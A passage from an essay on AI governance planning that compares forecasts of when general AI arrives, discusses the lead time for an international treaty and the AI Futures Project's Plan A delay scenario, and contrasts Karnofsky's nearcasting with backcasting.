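|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | June 2028 | June 2022 |
| Superintelligence, without decisive government action (AI Futures Project) | 2030 | 2024 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | October 2026 |
| AGI (superforecasters) | 2047 | 2041 |
| AGI (experts) | 2050 | 2044 |

Countries should have started years ago according to the earliest dates, but could wait until the 2040s according to the latest. The table's first row probably overstates the urgency, because weakly general AI may not be dangerous enough to need a treaty. But the forecasts are medians, so a cautious country would start earlier than the table suggests.

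People who accept the early dates can make the scheme fit in two ways. They can shorten the lead time, for example by starting with an agreement between the United States and China and adding other countries later, or they can delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project recommends delay in its scenario, Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments take decisive action that pushes superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. The latest start for the six-year scheme would then move from 2024 to 2034.

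A delay also needs an agreement that takes effect before 2030. Negotiators might start with a crude one, such as a limit on new data centres visible by satellite, and use the extra time to develop a better one. A planner would have to treat the two agreements as separate conditions with different dates, and without the first there would be no extra ten years.

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a prediction. The group calls Plan A a recommendation and says it is plausible enough to aim for. *Introducing Plan A*, a post by an *AI 2027* co-author, proposes using Plan A as a minimum standard. Voters could ask politicians who propose banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, whether they know where their policy leads and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A. This is a sensible use of a normative scenario even if nobody carries it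 out.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi reports that the loudest objection came from people who don't expect superintelligence soon and so see no reason to sacrifice much to slow down something that is already slow. He also notes that someone could compress the plan to "slow everything down", which is not exactly wrong but easy to misunderstand. That summary keeps the delay, because the plan is about the delay, but omits the measures that would make it safe and temporary.

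The objection is stronger against a halt than against preparing for one. If AGI is 25 years away, a halt now would sacrifice many years of medical and economic progress for little gain in safety. Research on how to verify an agreement would require a much smaller sacrifice, and countries could still use the results in 2045. Starting this research too early carries some risk, since inspectors might learn to count a kind of chip that nobody uses by then. But starting twenty years too late would be a worse mistake, so a planner who is unsure which forecasts to believe has good reason to do the research first.

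Politics may delay the start as well. In an earlier project, also called AI Pathways but separate from Foresight's, Metaculus held a two-day workshop where professional forecasters and subject specialists discussed policies to reduce AI risk. They thought meaningful American action was unlikely before 2027, but more likely if an AI incident occurred. They were most optimistic about restricting the export of AI models and limiting how outside programs could use them, particularly for requests that might help an AI system improve itself. If governments act mainly after incidents, planners may not be able to choose the start date, but they can shorten the lead time by having a draft agreement and tested equipment ready.

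### Planning for the world as it is

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a different response to short timelines, which he called "nearcasting". A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives soon and in a world otherwise much like today's. Developers have roughly their present techniques, the same few companies lead, and governments have the same laws. The nearcaster then asks what the people involved should do.

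Karnofsky used the approach to write stories of failure and success. His success stories depend on good choices by two main actors, a leading AI company and an organisation that sets standards and monitors whether developers follow them. He has also argued that people might avoid an AI takeover with much less competence than these stories require, even if the field of AI safety hardly grew, which is a reason for hope but gives planners little to do.

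A backcaster might conclude that safe AI requires an international inspectorate and then work out how to create one. A nearcaster would start from the fact that no inspectorate exists and ask what a company could do without one, such as keeping its most capable model inside the company until other developers' safety had improved. The nearcaster's advice is useful immediately, and she can't make the problem easier by assuming wiser governments, a restriction that many contest entries would have failed to meet.

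A nearcaster can also be wrong about how long present conditions will last. The 2024 safety plan resembled a nearcast in many ways, since it worked with existing companies and current techniques and expected no halt to AI development. Within two years, US policy had turned against it and the company policies had weakened. If AGI arrives in 2047, today's conditions will be a poor guide to conditions then.

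Dreborg's test about trends also counts against nearcasting, because a nearcaster takes much of the present trend as given. If competition between companies makes AI unsafe, advice that assumes the competition will continue can reduce the harm but may never lead to an agreement to end the competition. A nearcaster could reply that even a desirable agreement isn't an option if it takes six years and only three are left.

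Planners can use different methods for different conditions. They could adapt the technique from the European water workshops and backcast the same safe outcome in two worlds. In one, general AI arrives in 2029 under present laws, and in the other it arrives in 2045 after two decades of political change. Better security at AI companies might appear in both backcasts, so work on it could begin at once. A treaty with full inspections might appear only in the second. The planners would then know that they need a substitute for the treaty in the first world and have about three years to put it in place.
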